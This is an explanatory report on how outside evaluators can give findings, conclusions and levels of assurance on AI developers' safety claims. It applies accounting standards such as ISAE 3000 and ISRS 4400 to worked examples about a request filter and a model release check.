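# Assurance levels in external evaluations of AI developers' safety claims

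## What an outside evaluator of a safety claim can report

Companies that build advanced AI systems make public claims about safety, such as that a model refuses to help with weapons, that a filter blocks dangerous requests, or that the company releases nothing before a safety team has approved it. In an external evaluation, someone outside the company checks such a claim. The evaluator may be an accounting firm, a nonprofit testing group, a university team or a government institute. On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a White House accord promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

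An evaluator may deliver test results, a list of advice or a verdict, and evaluators told NPR that no standards govern what goes into their reports. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may do the evaluations or what independence requires, so two developers could keep the same promise through checks of very different rigour. Desai heads a firm that sells such assessments and has an interest in stricter rules, but the accord does leave both points undefined.

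### The three parties

Much of the vocabulary for these checks comes from accounting, particularly *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) standard for checks on anything other than a company's past financial accounts. Every engagement under it has at least three parties. Here, the developer is responsible for what is being examined, the external evaluator gathers evidence about it, and other people use the report to make decisions, such as a hospital choosing a model, an insurer pricing a policy, or a regulator. The developer may be one of the readers but never the only one, because the purpose is to raise someone else's confidence.

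The developer may also commission the check of its own claim. Accountants regard this as ordinary, and it is one reason they care so much about independence. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls and then issues a favourable report on them.

The parties also have to agree on who measures the system. In what accountants call an attestation engagement, the developer measures its own system and the evaluator checks the result. In a direct engagement, the evaluator does the measuring. The evaluator is then still independent of the developer but, as the IAASB concedes, not of its own measurement.

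### Two claims

Suppose that a developer makes two safety claims.

- Claim A: its filter lets through fewer than 1 in 100 prohibited requests.
- Claim B: all 40 model releases this year passed its written release check.

The filter is software that screens what people ask before the model answers. The release check is a document listing the tests and signatures that the company requires before it releases a model.

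Claim A concerns how the software responds to requests. No archive records this, so an evaluator has to send requests and count the results. Any count is only a sample because the possible requests are endless. The result also depends on the test conditions. People who want forbidden help reword their requests until something works, and the developer may change the filter a week after the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is hard to ensure test results are informative outside the test settings.

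Claim B concerns 40 releases that have already happened. The developer's files should show whether each one passed the check, and an evaluator can read all 40 files. However, somebody may have backdated a signature or filled in the form without running the tests. The list may also omit a 41st release, perhaps a model that only the company's own staff used. Claim B also doesn't cover how demanding the check was, so it would still be true if 40 dangerous models had passed an undemanding one.

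In accounting, the IAASB groups a company's compliance with rules and the fitness of a software package together as aspects of "behavior". For AI, it is more useful to separate them, because the evidence for each is so different.

A conclusion about a process ordinarily covers only the period the evaluator examined, so a favourable report on claim B does not cover the next release. Readers of claim A, however, nearly always want to know about next month. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for auditing the leading AI companies, that changes to a system can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

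### Criteria and evidence

Nobody can check either claim until the parties have set the criteria the evaluator will use to judge whether it is true. Claim A needs a definition of "prohibited", a way of choosing the requests, and a rule for what counts as getting through, including whether a partial answer counts. Claim B needs the text of the release check and a definition of a release.

The IAASB asks that criteria be relevant to readers' decisions, complete, reliable enough that different evaluators would reach much the same answer, free from bias, and understandable. The criteria must also be available to readers. If a developer tested its filter only on requests it had used to train the filter, its criteria would be biased. A developer that said only "our models are safe" would give the evaluator nothing to test, because vague descriptions of expectations do not count as criteria.

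A large amount of poor evidence may not make up for a lack of good evidence, and even good evidence is usually persuasive rather than conclusive. Accountants judge the quality of evidence by a few rules of thumb, all of which have exceptions. Evidence from outside the company is better than evidence from inside it, what the evaluator observed directly is better than what somebody described, and a record made at the time is better than a later recollection. For claim A, requests that the evaluator itself sends therefore normally count for more than the developer's test log. For claim B, a time-stamped file counts for more than an interview with the release manager.

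### Findings, recommendations and conclusions

From the same evidence an evaluator can produce four different outputs.

| Output | Example for claim A | Example for claim B |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | "We sent 1,000 prohibited requests and 7 got through." | "The files for 39 of the 40 releases contain a signed check; one file contains none." |
| Recommendation | "The developer should train the filter on more languages." | "The developer should block any release that lacks a signed check." |
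| Conclusion | "The filter lets through fewer than 1 in 100 prohibited requests." | "One release did not pass the check, so the claim is wrong." |
| Conclusion with a stated level of assurance | "We obtained reasonable assurance, and in our opinion the claim is fairly stated." | "We obtained reasonable assurance, and in our opinion the claim is not fairly stated." |

A finding is a factual result that another person could verify. IAASB's *ISRS 4400 (Revised)* (2020), the standard for engagements that report only findings, explains this to mean that different practitioners who perform the same procedures should get equivalent results. The definition excludes opinions, conclusions and recommendations.

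A conclusion is the evaluator's own judgement on whether the claim holds, and it goes further than the findings. Seven requests in 1,000 is a rate of 0.7 percent, which is consistent with claim A, but a filter that let through exactly 1 in 100, and so failed the claim, would still let through 7 or fewer in a sample of that size about 22 percent of the time. The chance of it letting through 4 or fewer would be about 3 percent. Whether the 1,000 requests resemble the ones that determined people send is a harder question, and arithmetic can't settle it. The missing file on claim B leaves a similar gap, because nobody may have run the check, or somebody may have lost the form.

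An evaluator who reports only findings leaves these questions to the reader, while one who gives a conclusion answers them and takes responsibility for the answer. Giving a conclusion also changes the work, because under the IAASB's rules the evaluator then decides which procedures to perform and may need to perform more if something unexpected turns up.

Recommendations are advice on what to change, and an evaluator may make many of them even when the claim is true. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI ran its own experiments on whether a malicious actor could retrain the model into something dangerous, and asked outside assessors to review its methods. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the company adopted some of their recommendations and published its reasons for declining others. Such advice can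 improve the evidence for a claim even if no outsider has said whether the claim holds. Accountants' reports keep the conclusion visibly separate from findings and recommendations, and make clear that the additional material is not meant to weaken it, because a reader who saw a favourable conclusion followed by a dozen suggestions could not otherwise tell whether the suggestions were reservations.

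Some conclusions can be read as either a finding or a judgement. In a sample conclusion from Brundage and colleagues, a three-week evaluation "found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". This could mean that the testers tried and nothing worked, or that they judged the system to lack the ability. How well the finding supports the judgement depends on how hard the testers looked and how much they took on trust, which a stated level of assurance is meant to convey. Accountants use two levels, reasonable assurance and the lower limited assurance, while Brundage and colleagues propose four for AI companies.

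### Confidence in the conclusion

A level of assurance measures how confident the evaluator is in the conclusion, not how good the system is. Brundage and colleagues note that an auditor could in principle reach a high-assurance conclusion that a company's safeguards are very poor. If 400 of 1,000 prohibited requests get through, the evaluator can be almost certain that claim A is false.

An evaluator can also get a clean result and still have little ground for confidence in it. Suppose the evaluator has time to test only 50 requests, and the filter blocks them all. The filter may be excellent, but one that let through 1 in 100 would also block all 50 about 60 percent of the time (0.99^50 ≈ 0.61).

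Refuting a safety claim often takes less evidence than confirming it. One release shown to have gone out without passing the check refutes claim B, whereas confirming the claim takes all 40 files and some way of knowing that there was no 41st release. Even so, readers may seldom see a confident verdict of "poor". Brundage and colleagues expect auditors and developers to work together, with a chance for the developer to fix problems before publication. Readers who mostly see favourable conclusions can easily come to interpret "high assurance" as "very safe".

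An evaluator can be rightly certain of a safety claim that sets a low bar, and the risk may still be unacceptable. Suppose a developer claims that its filter lets through fewer than 1 in 100 prohibited requests, and the true rate is just under that. If someone sends 100 different prohibited requests, each with the same independent chance of getting through, at least one will get through about 63 percent of the time. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the requests are for, not on how confident the evaluator is in the claim.

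### "Audit", "assessment" and "evaluation"

The name of an engagement is a poor guide to what it produces. OpenAI defines third-party assessments as "evaluations conducted on frontier models", and includes outside laboratories' own tests, reviews of method that end in recommendations, and sessions in which subject experts try the model and score its usefulness. Brundage and colleagues instead treat evaluation (measuring or analysing a system or company) and verification (confirming a specific claim) as parts of an assessment, and define an audit as a systematic assessment that provides assurance. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* uses "third-party AI assessment" for all of these activities. The accounting firm EY (2025) notes that people sometimes call AI assessments "AI audits" or "AI assurance".

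In accounting, the IAASB tells practitioners whose report gives no assurance to avoid using "assurance", "audit" or "review" inappropriately. A testing laboratory that has never adopted the accountants' framework can use any of these words. Brundage and colleagues call work at their lowest assurance level an audit, though they admit it would not qualify as one by the standards of some other fields. Loose naming harms the people who rely on the reports. Desai worries that when major risks lie outside the scope of a check, customers might mistake its limited findings for a broader endorsement of the system.

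It is safer to ignore the title and look for a sentence in which the evaluator states whether the claim holds. The main forms of external evaluation are sorted below by whether they include such a sentence.

Forms that end in a conclusion:

- assurance engagements under professional standards, which state a level of assurance;
- control reports, in which an auditor gives an opinion on a company's internal controls, and management-system certificates, in which a certifier decides that a company's way of managing a risk meets a published standard;
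- expert reviews of a developer's own risk report, which usually end in a judgement with no stated level;
- audits at one of the proposed AI Assurance Levels.

Forms that report findings only:

- agreed-upon procedures, in which the evaluator performs a fixed list of steps;
- outside testing of models in its basic form, although some testers add a conclusion of their own.

When outsiders do an assessment inside the company, with access like an employee's, it can have either outcome, depending on the terms they and the company agree on.

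## Reasonable and limited assurance

An assurance engagement provides either reasonable or limited assurance, and the parties agree on the level before the work begins. The IAASB defines both levels in ISAE 3000. American accountants call a reasonable assurance engagement an examination and a limited assurance engagement a review, and according to the Journal of Accountancy, they based their rules for both on ISAE 3000. An examination provides the same level of assurance as an audit of a company's accounts, a level that the Center for Audit Quality (2022), which represents US auditors, describes as "high but not absolute".

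Suppose a developer asks for assurance on claim B, that all 40 of its model releases this year passed its written release check. The evaluator follows the same steps at either level, but does more work in some of them for reasonable assurance.

### Accepting the engagement

Before accepting the work, the evaluator must check that it meets the IAASB's preconditions. The evaluator must be independent and competent. The developer must take responsibility for what is being examined, which must be identifiable and possible to measure consistently. The criteria must be suitable and available to readers. The evaluator must expect to get the necessary evidence and must put the conclusion in writing. The engagement must also have a rational purpose. If a precondition isn't met and the developer can't fix that, the evaluator must decline the work unless a law requires it. Even then, the evaluator must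 not cite the standard in the report.

AI companies guard their internal records closely, which makes evidence hard to get. A developer might offer to show only summaries of the 40 release files. If the evaluator believes that such a limit would make any conclusion impossible, it must refuse the engagement under the IAASB's rules.

The rational purpose test concerns what the developer has left out. The IAASB gives the example of a company that seeks assurance on a few programmes with good environmental results, and tells the evaluator to consider whether the company is not reporting more significant programmes that did worse. A developer that sought assurance on its release check, but made no claim about how its own staff use models before release, would raise a similar doubt. The evaluator should also consider who chose the criteria, and whether the developer mainly wants to attach a respected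 name to its claim.

### Suitable criteria

The criteria for claim B are the release check and the definition of a release. They could fail any of the IAASB's five tests of suitability.

| Test | A failure for claim B |
|---|---|
| Relevance | The check covers only whether the user manual is ready. |
| Completeness | The definition of a release excludes models sold to a single large customer. |
| Reliability | The check requires "adequate" testing and does not define it. |
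| Neutrality | The developer chose the tests after seeing which ones its models had passed. |
| Understandability | The check refers to tests by internal code names. |

The same tests apply to limited assurance, so if a developer's commitments are too vague for an examination, they are also too vague for a review.

Evaluators may presume that criteria are suitable if the criteria are relevant to what readers need to know and come from a law or from a recognised expert body that followed an open process. A developer may also write its own criteria, as it did with the release check. The evaluator may then need to do more work to establish that they are suitable, and the IAASB considers it desirable for the report's readers to agree that the criteria serve the readers' purposes. The developer's criteria are unsuitable if they lead to a misleading report.

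### Materiality

Almost any set of 40 files will contain some mistakes. An error or omission is material if one could reasonably expect it to influence readers' decisions. The evaluator judges materiality by the needs that readers share, and assumes that they know something about the subject and will read with reasonable care.

Both the size and the nature of an error matter. If a manager signed the check for a minor update a day late, few readers of claim B would care. If a release skipped the check, the error would be material, because the claim is about all 40. A forged signature is more serious than a lost page because forgery is deliberate, and the IAASB lists intent among the factors to weigh. Small errors can also add up, as late signatures in 25 files would suggest that managers approve models after releasing them.

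There is no formula for the harder cases. The IAASB describes a company that complied with nine provisions of a law and broke a tenth, and lets the evaluator judge whether the company complied with the law as a whole.

Materiality is the same at both levels because it depends on what readers need to know. The difference is that the evaluator accepts a greater chance of missing a material error in a limited assurance engagement than in a reasonable assurance engagement.

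### Engagement risk

Accountants use the term "engagement risk" for the risk that the evaluator reaches an inappropriate conclusion when the claim is materially wrong. The IAASB divides this risk into three parts.

- Inherent risk is the chance of a material error in the claim before anyone at the company checks it.
- Control risk is the chance that the company's own controls fail to prevent or correct such an error.
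- Detection risk is the chance that the evaluator's procedures then miss it.

A common way to illustrate the idea is to multiply the three. Suppose that inherent risk is 0.8, control risk is 0.5 and detection risk is 0.1:

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.04, or 4 percent.

The evaluator cannot directly influence the first two numbers but can change the third by doing more or less work. If a lighter engagement has a detection risk of 0.4, engagement risk rises to 16 percent.

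The risk to a reader who holds a favourable report is somewhat higher than these products. In 100 engagements with the first set of numbers, an error arises in 80, and the companies' controls catch it in 40. The evaluators catch 36 of the remaining 40 errors. If they raise no false alarms, they issue favourable reports on the other 64 claims, of which 4, or about 6 percent, are wrong. With a detection risk of 0.4, they issue 76 favourable reports, of which 16, or about 21 percent, are wrong.

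All of these figures are invented. The IAASB sets no numbers for either level, does not multiply the three parts in the standard, and leaves the whole matter to professional judgement. When it revised the standard, some commenters wanted it to attach labels such as "high" and "moderate" to the two levels. The IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2013) explains that the board refused because neither it nor practitioners could state precise levels across such varied subjects. A further difficulty for AI is that nobody has a long record of past errors in claims about release checks from which to estimate inherent or control risk.

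Limited assurance can therefore range from an increase in readers' confidence that is only "clearly more than inconsequential", in the IAASB's words, to just short of reasonable assurance. Two limited assurance reports on the same claim could rest on very different amounts of work.

### Looking for errors

At both levels, the evaluator asks whether anyone at the developer knows of actual, suspected or alleged deliberate errors in the claim, then works out where the claim is most likely to be wrong. For claim B, this might be a launch rushed to match a competitor's, or a model that reached customers by an unusual route such as a private trial. The evaluator's steps after this differ between the two levels.

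| Step | Reasonable assurance (examination) | Limited assurance (review) |
|---|---|---|
| Likely errors | Identify and assess the risks of material error | Identify areas where a material error is likely |
| The developer's controls | Evaluate the design of the relevant controls, and confirm by more than interviews that they exist | Consider the process by which the developer prepared the claim |
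| Evidence | Test whether controls work, where the evaluator relies on them; examine more items | Often rely more on interviews and comparisons of figures; examine fewer items |
| Surprises | Revise the assessment of risk and change the planned work | Do extra work if the claim may be materially wrong |
| Conclusion | "In our opinion, the claim is fairly stated in all material respects." | "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the claim is materially wrong." |

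In an examination of claim B, the evaluator would ask what stops an employee from releasing a model without a signed check. If the developer says its software blocks such releases, the evaluator could ask an engineer to try to release a dummy model without a signature, and watch the result. The evaluator could also rerun some of the tests recorded in the files, and compare the dates of signatures with the times when the software made each model available.

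In a review, the evaluator might ask the release manager how the developer compiled the list of 40, compare the list with public announcements, and read a few files. American reviews consist mostly of interviews and analytical procedures, which compare figures to see whether they look plausible. This works reasonably well for accounts, where an unexplained jump in profit stands out, but a release check produces few figures to compare. In 2026 the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the US accountants' professional body, proposed revised rules. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards*, the draft reaffirms that interviews alone are not enough for limited assurance and requires other procedures where a subject has no numbers to analyse. Accounting Today's *AICPA proposes changes to sustainability attestation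 standards* reports that the rules would take effect only in June 2029.

At either level, the evaluator must also ask the developer for written representations, which are formal statements that it has handed over all the relevant information it knows of and that the claim is correct. For claim B, the evaluator would probably also want a signed statement that there was no 41st release. The IAASB regards such statements as necessary evidence, but never sufficient on their own. If an executive refuses to sign one, the evaluator may treat the refusal as evidence too.

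Evaluators may accept documents as genuine unless they have a reason for doubt. This is a weakness for claim B, because someone inside the company could backdate a signature convincingly enough to raise no doubt. Time stamps from systems outside the release team's control would help, but an assurance engagement does not test documents for forgery as thoroughly as a forensic investigation would.

An evaluator may find midway through the work that the evidence needed for reasonable assurance is unavailable. The developer might then suggest a limited assurance report instead. The IAASB does not accept missing evidence as a reason to change the level, because readers would receive a weaker report without learning that the evaluator had been unable to reach reasonable assurance.

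### Sampling the 40 releases

An evaluator could read all 40 files, but each may hold hundreds of pages of test results, so the evaluator might read only 10. Suppose one of the 40 releases is defective, meaning it did not pass the check, and anyone who read its file would see this. An evaluator who picks 10 files at random has a 30/40, or 75 percent, chance of missing the defective release. Using that figure as the detection risk in the earlier formula gives an engagement risk of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 30 percent.

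If three releases are defective, the chance of missing all of them is

(30/40) × (29/39) × (28/38) ≈ 0.41, or about 41 percent.

If only one release were defective, the evaluator would have to read 36 files to cut the chance of missing it to 10 percent. If three were defective, reading 21 files would be enough to cut the chance of missing all three to 10 percent. Sampling is much better at finding common failures than rare ones, but in AI safety a single rare failure may matter most.

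This arithmetic assumes that each file has the same chance of selection. If the developer chooses which files to show and knows which release is defective, it can leave that file out, and the evaluator will miss it whether they read 10 files or 39. An honest developer can also bias the sample, for instance by handing over the files that are easiest to find, which are likely to come from its best-organised teams. A random draw also fails if the developer supplies an incomplete list, because a sample from a list of 40 releases cannot include the 41st. Advance notice gives staff time to tidy up the chosen files.

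The evaluator can solve this by controlling the selection. It could build its own list of releases from server logs or customer invoices, draw the sample from that list, and name the files only on the day it examines them. The IAASB warns that discussing the planned procedures in detail with the company may make them too predictable.

### The wording of the conclusion

At reasonable assurance, the evaluator concludes that the claim holds, while at limited assurance the evaluator reports only having noticed nothing to suggest the claim is false. The value of a limited assurance conclusion therefore depends heavily on how hard the evaluator looked. For this reason the IAASB requires a summary of the work in every report and expects a more detailed one at limited assurance. The evaluator must also tell readers that limited assurance is "substantially lower" than reasonable assurance.

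Some commenters on the draft standard feared that readers might take the longer summary of procedures as a sign of more assurance. The IAASB thought that the compulsory statement about the lower level of assurance would reduce this risk. The Center for Audit Quality has argued that readers may be less likely to misunderstand an examination than a review, because an examination gives the same level of assurance as a financial audit. Readers of AI safety reports may know little about either examinations or reviews, and a headline that a developer's claim "received independent assurance" would be accurate for both.

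### Qualified, adverse and disclaimed conclusions

The evaluator may be unable to give the favourable conclusion the developer hoped for, either because the claim is materially wrong or because of a scope limitation, meaning the evaluator could not get evidence it needed. In both cases the form of the conclusion depends on whether the effect on the claim is confined or pervasive. These are simplified examples for claim B at reasonable assurance.

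| Problem | Confined effect | Pervasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is materially wrong | Qualified conclusion: "Except for one release in May, which skipped the check, the claim is fairly stated." | Adverse conclusion: "Because 15 releases skipped the check, the claim is not fairly stated." |
| Evidence is missing | Qualified conclusion: "Except for the possible effects of two missing files, the claim is fairly stated." | Disclaimer: "Because we could not examine 30 of the files, we do not express a conclusion." |

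An effect is pervasive if it extends beyond specific parts of the claim, affects a substantial proportion of it, or concerns a disclosure that is fundamental to readers' understanding. A single failure in 40 would often lead to a qualified conclusion, but it could lead to an adverse one if the release in question was the company's main product and most customers used it.

A scope limitation alone can lead to a qualified conclusion or a disclaimer but never to an adverse conclusion, because an adverse conclusion requires evidence that the claim is wrong. If the evaluator finds a release that skipped the check and also cannot see 30 of the other files, the IAASB requires the evaluator to describe both problems in the report. A developer therefore can't keep a known failure out of the report by withholding the rest of its files to force a disclaimer.

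A missing document is not always a scope limitation. If an employee accidentally deleted a signed form, test logs and emails may still show that the check took place. If the developer blocks access, the evaluator has to consider what else may be wrong, and may withdraw where the law allows. The AICPA's proposal for American accountants would go further, according to the Journal of Accountancy. In a review where missing evidence could have a material and pervasive effect, accountants should withdraw if practicable and disclaim only if they can't. Withdrawal protects the evaluator's reputation, but it may leave the public with no report and no indication that an evaluation was attempted.

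### Independence, quality management and liability

Readers can't repeat the evaluator's work, so they need some reason to trust it. The IAASB relies first on the ethics code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, which lists five kinds of threat to an evaluator's objectivity. With an AI developer they might look like this:

- self-interest, if the evaluator owns shares in the developer;
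- self-review, if the evaluator helped to design the release check;
- advocacy, if the evaluator has promoted the developer's position in public;
- familiarity, if the same people have worked with the developer for many years;
- intimidation, if the developer threatens to sue over an unfavourable report.

The evaluator must remove the threat, reduce it to an acceptable level or withdraw. The code also has rules on fees, gifts, loans and jobs with the client. It covers how the evaluator appears to others as well as the evaluator's actual state of mind.

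Quality management is the second support. The evaluator's firm must have a system for training staff, deciding which clients to accept and monitoring its own work. In some engagements, a reviewer examines the main judgements before the evaluator dates the report. The evaluator must also keep a file that would let an experienced practitioner outside the engagement understand what the team did and why. Firms usually keep these files for at least five years, so if a claim later proves false, someone can look for where the work went wrong.

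Legal liability is less certain. A hospital that relied on a mistaken report about claim B might want to sue the evaluator, but ISAE 3000 has no rule on whether it could. The IAASB notes that any legal duty to a particular reader depends on the circumstances and the jurisdiction. An evaluator may also restrict a report to named readers, but without such a restriction it still doesn't necessarily owe everyone else a duty. The prospect of a lawsuit probably makes firms more careful, but an assurance report may not give members of the public a right to compensation.

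Evaluators do not have to be accountants to use ISAE 3000. An AI testing organisation could use it if it had assurance skills, followed ethics and quality rules at least as demanding as the accountants' own, and named those rules in its report. Some commenters on the draft standard objected that this would make quality uneven. The IAASB replied that it could not stop people from claiming to follow its standards, and that it preferred to set clear requirements for those who did. Accounting firms are short of AI expertise. They may bring in outside specialists, but they keep sole responsibility for the conclusion.

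### Do AI safety claims have suitable criteria?

Suitable criteria may be the hardest precondition for AI companies to meet. Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* lists the lack of them among the more prominent obstacles to assurance over AI systems. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) provides the best evidence on developers' own commitments. It examines twelve companies' safety frameworks, which are public policies on how each company identifies and limits catastrophic risks from its models. It scores each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

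The scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues concluded that vague commitments made it difficult to tell whether companies had kept them. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on stating, in terms outsiders could verify, how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them. Such commitments fail the IAASB's reliability test because two competent evaluators could look at the same model and disagree about whether the company had kept them.

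Optional promises are another obstacle. In one version of Google DeepMind's framework, the company's safety case, its structured argument that a model is safe enough, "will be updated" through further testing and revised threat models. In the next version, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". An evaluator could check the earlier promise by looking for the updates. The later wording lets the company either update the safety case or leave it alone, so an evaluator would have almost nothing to check. Some companies also measured their risk against that of competitors, so the benchmark can move even if nothing changes at the company.

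Frameworks earned points for covering many practices in firm and detailed language. A framework with a single precise promise would score close to zero, even though that promise could be a suitable criterion, so a score of 8 percent does not mean that an evaluator could check only 8 percent of a company's commitments. Stelling and colleagues also read only the published frameworks. A company may have much more exact internal procedures, which an evaluator could use as criteria if the report's readers could see them too. Anthropic has since replaced the policy that they scored.

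Other findings in the study support the view that narrow claims are ready for assurance now. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50 percent for their procedures on whether to develop or release a model, and six scored 75 percent for stating clearly when a model may proceed and who decides. Claim B is about this kind of procedure. G42 had committed to annual external audits of compliance with its framework. Anthropic had promised outside reviews about once a year of whether it followed its procedures, but not of the results.

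The IAASB allows an evaluator to give assurance on one aspect of a subject when only that aspect has suitable criteria, although the evaluator may need to state in the report that it does not cover the whole subject. One of the IAASB's examples is a claim that a company's governance structure conformed to set criteria over a period. Auditors already give conclusions on whether large online platforms comply with EU law. There is no obvious reason why they couldn't do the same for claim B if the release check is precise and they have access to the files.

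The case for narrow claims is persuasive but incomplete, because precision is only one of the five tests. A precise release check that left out the most dangerous capabilities would still fail on completeness. Claim A, that a filter lets through fewer than 1 in 100 prohibited requests, could also receive assurance for a fixed set of requests on a stated date, but that assurance would not cover requests people invent later. A claim that a model's overall risk is acceptable cannot receive assurance until someone defines "acceptable" in terms that different evaluators would apply in the same way.

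A web search in December 2026 found no published assurance report on a frontier developer's safety claims, leaving aside SOC 2 reports on controls over data and systems. The search may have missed some, and a report restricted to named readers might never appear online. By contrast, 73 percent of the S&P 500 companies that reported sustainability information in 2023 obtained outside assurance over at least part of it, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed Attestation Changes*. Brundage and colleagues find that even the best outside assessments in AI lack features that are standard in more established industries, such as auditors' extensive use of non-public information. Claim B could not receive assurance without such information, because the 40 release files are the developer's private records.

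## Agreed-upon procedures: findings without a conclusion

In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the evaluator performs a fixed list of steps and reports the result of each. Readers then draw their own conclusions. These engagements are common outside AI. The examples in the IAASB's *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2020), or ISRS 4400, include lottery draws, airline passenger numbers and the destruction of counterfeit goods. Under paragraph 6, the work is not an audit, a review or other assurance engagement.

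### Agreeing the procedures

The IAASB calls whoever hires the evaluator the engaging party. For claim B, that all 40 of a developer's model releases this year passed its written release check, the engaging party could be the developer, a regulator, or a hospital thinking of buying a model. The engaging party and the evaluator agree on the procedures, unless a law prescribes them, and other readers may take part. The engaging party must then acknowledge that the procedures are appropriate for the purpose of the engagement, and the evaluator doesn't vouch for this.

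Paragraphs 21 and 22 cover what the evaluator must refuse. It has to understand the purpose of the work, and must decline if it knows of anything suggesting that the procedures are inappropriate for that purpose. One of the IAASB's warning signs is a list of procedures that someone selected to bias readers' decisions. The evaluator must also decline if:

- the engaging party will not acknowledge that the procedures are appropriate;
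- the evaluator does not expect to get the information it needs to perform them;
- nobody can describe the procedures and findings objectively, in terms that every reader would take the same way;
- the evaluator has reason to believe that it would breach its ethical rules, or any independence rules that apply.

Paragraph 13(f) limits findings to verifiable facts, so the procedures have to be concrete. An evaluator could be asked to "compare the tests in each file with the tests listed in the release check", but not to "evaluate whether the safety tests were adequate", because two evaluators could disagree about what counts as adequate.

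The evaluator needs the engaging party's agreement to add a procedure, whereas in an assurance engagement it could add one on its own. Suppose the evaluator notices a news story about a model missing from the developer's list of 40. It must judge how to respond to this sign that the records may be misleading, and it may propose another procedure.

### A specimen report on claim B

Suppose the developer hires an accounting firm, and the report's intended reader is a hospital group. A shortened version of the report, modelled on the IAASB's specimen about purchasing contracts, might look like this.

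> Agreed-upon procedures report on model releases, 1 January to 31 December
>
> This report is intended to help the hospital group decide whether the developer's releases passed its written release check. It may not suit any other purpose. The developer is responsible for the releases and has acknowledged that the procedures are appropriate. We make no representation about whether the procedures are appropriate.

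| Procedure | Finding |
|---|---|
| 1. Obtain the developer's list of releases for the period. Compare it with the launch announcements on the developer's website. | The list contained 40 releases. The website announced 31 launches, and all 31 models were on the list. |
| 2. For each release on the list, inspect the file for a release-check form with a signature in the box marked "safety lead". | All 40 files contained a form with a signature in that box. |
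| 3. For each release, compare the date beside the signature with the launch date in the server log. | For 39 releases, the signature date was the same as the launch date or earlier. For one release, the launch date was 12 May and the signature date was 15 May. The release manager told us that the safety lead had approved the launch by telephone on 11 May. |

> This was not an assurance engagement, and we express no opinion or conclusion. If we had performed further procedures, we might have found and reported other matters. No independence requirements applied to us for this engagement.

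Paragraph 30 requires all of these disclaimers, although the wording on independence depends on whether any independence rules apply. A full report would also identify the standard and the ethical and quality rules that the evaluator followed. If the evaluator adds a summary of the findings, it must warn that the summary is no substitute for reading the full report.

The finding on the late signature includes the release manager's explanation, which the evaluator has not checked. The IAASB's specimen also includes an unchecked explanation. In 26 of the specimen's 37 contracts, the amount paid differed from the amount agreed, and management attributed every difference to a 1 percent rise in sales tax. Recalculating the 26 amounts would be easy, but none of the listed procedures requires it.

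### Sentences the evaluator may not write

The evaluator could not add any of these sentences to the findings on claim B.

| Sentence | Problem |
|---|---|
| "Nothing came to our attention to suggest that a release skipped the check." | This is a limited assurance conclusion. |
| "We certify that 39 releases passed the check." | "Certify" implies a conclusion, and the evaluator looked only at signatures and dates. |
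| "The late signature is not material." | The evaluator is deciding what matters to the reader. |
| "In our view, the release manager's explanation is plausible." | This is an opinion. |
| "Signatures generally came before launches." | The reader cannot tell how many did not. |

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US listed companies, has a standard for this work, *AT Section 201*, that forbids the "nothing came to my attention" wording even when every result is clean. An evaluator who has inspected a sample of shipping dates should instead write that no date in the sample fell after 31 December. That sentence covers only the documents inspected, whereas "nothing came to my attention" can lead readers to assume that the evaluator looked for problems more widely.

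The IAASB is less strict about single words, but warns that "material", "review" and "significant" may mislead in some contexts. The parties can avoid the word "material" by agreeing on a numerical threshold in advance, such as listing only signatures more than two days late. Without such a threshold, the PCAOB's rules require the evaluator to report every finding, however trivial.

### What the reader must decide alone

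The hospital group first has to decide whether the procedures were enough. None of the three would show whether anyone ran the signed-off tests, or reveal a 41st release that the developer never announced.

The hospital group must then decide how much the late signature matters. Customers used the model for three days before anyone signed the form. The group might accept a telephone approval for a minor update, or it might regard a launch without a signature as the kind of shortcut that a release check should prevent.

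Whether claim B is true depends on the wording of the release check. If the safety lead must sign before launch, one release failed the check and the claim is false. If the safety lead need only approve the launch, the claim may be true, provided the telephone call took place. The hospital group would need to see the release check to know which rule applies, but the evaluator need not attach it.

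### The American rules

The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, revised its standard for agreed-upon procedures, AT-C 215, for reports dated on or after 15 July 2021. Previously, every named reader had to take responsibility for the sufficiency of the procedures. EY's *AICPA allows agreed-upon procedures engagements to be performed in more situations* (2019) explains that only the engaging party must now agree to the procedures and acknowledge in writing that they are appropriate for the engagement's purpose. The accountant must warn other readers that the procedures may not cover everything that interests them, and that they are responsible for judging whether the procedures suit their needs.

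Journal of Accountancy's *More flexibility for agreed-upon procedures* (2020) illustrates the change with a landlord who commissions procedures on a building's maintenance costs and wants to send the report to the tenants. The tenants used to have to agree in advance that the procedures were sufficient, but now the landlord's acknowledgement is enough. The PCAOB keeps the older rule in its separate standard. Under that standard, the accountant should not report unless the named readers accept responsibility for whether the procedures are sufficient, and only those readers may use the report.

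AT-C 215 is now close to ISRS 4400, but it is stricter on independence. American accountants must be independent of the party responsible for the subject, with a narrow exception when a law obliges them to take the work. The IAASB requires objectivity but not independence, unless a law, contract or other rule requires it. A firm that helped write the release check could therefore, in principle, report on it under ISRS 4400. The IAASB considered making evaluators disclose that they were not independent, but some commenters objected that this would lower the perceived value of the findings. The board dropped the idea, reasoning that these engagements had no independence rules to judge evaluators against.

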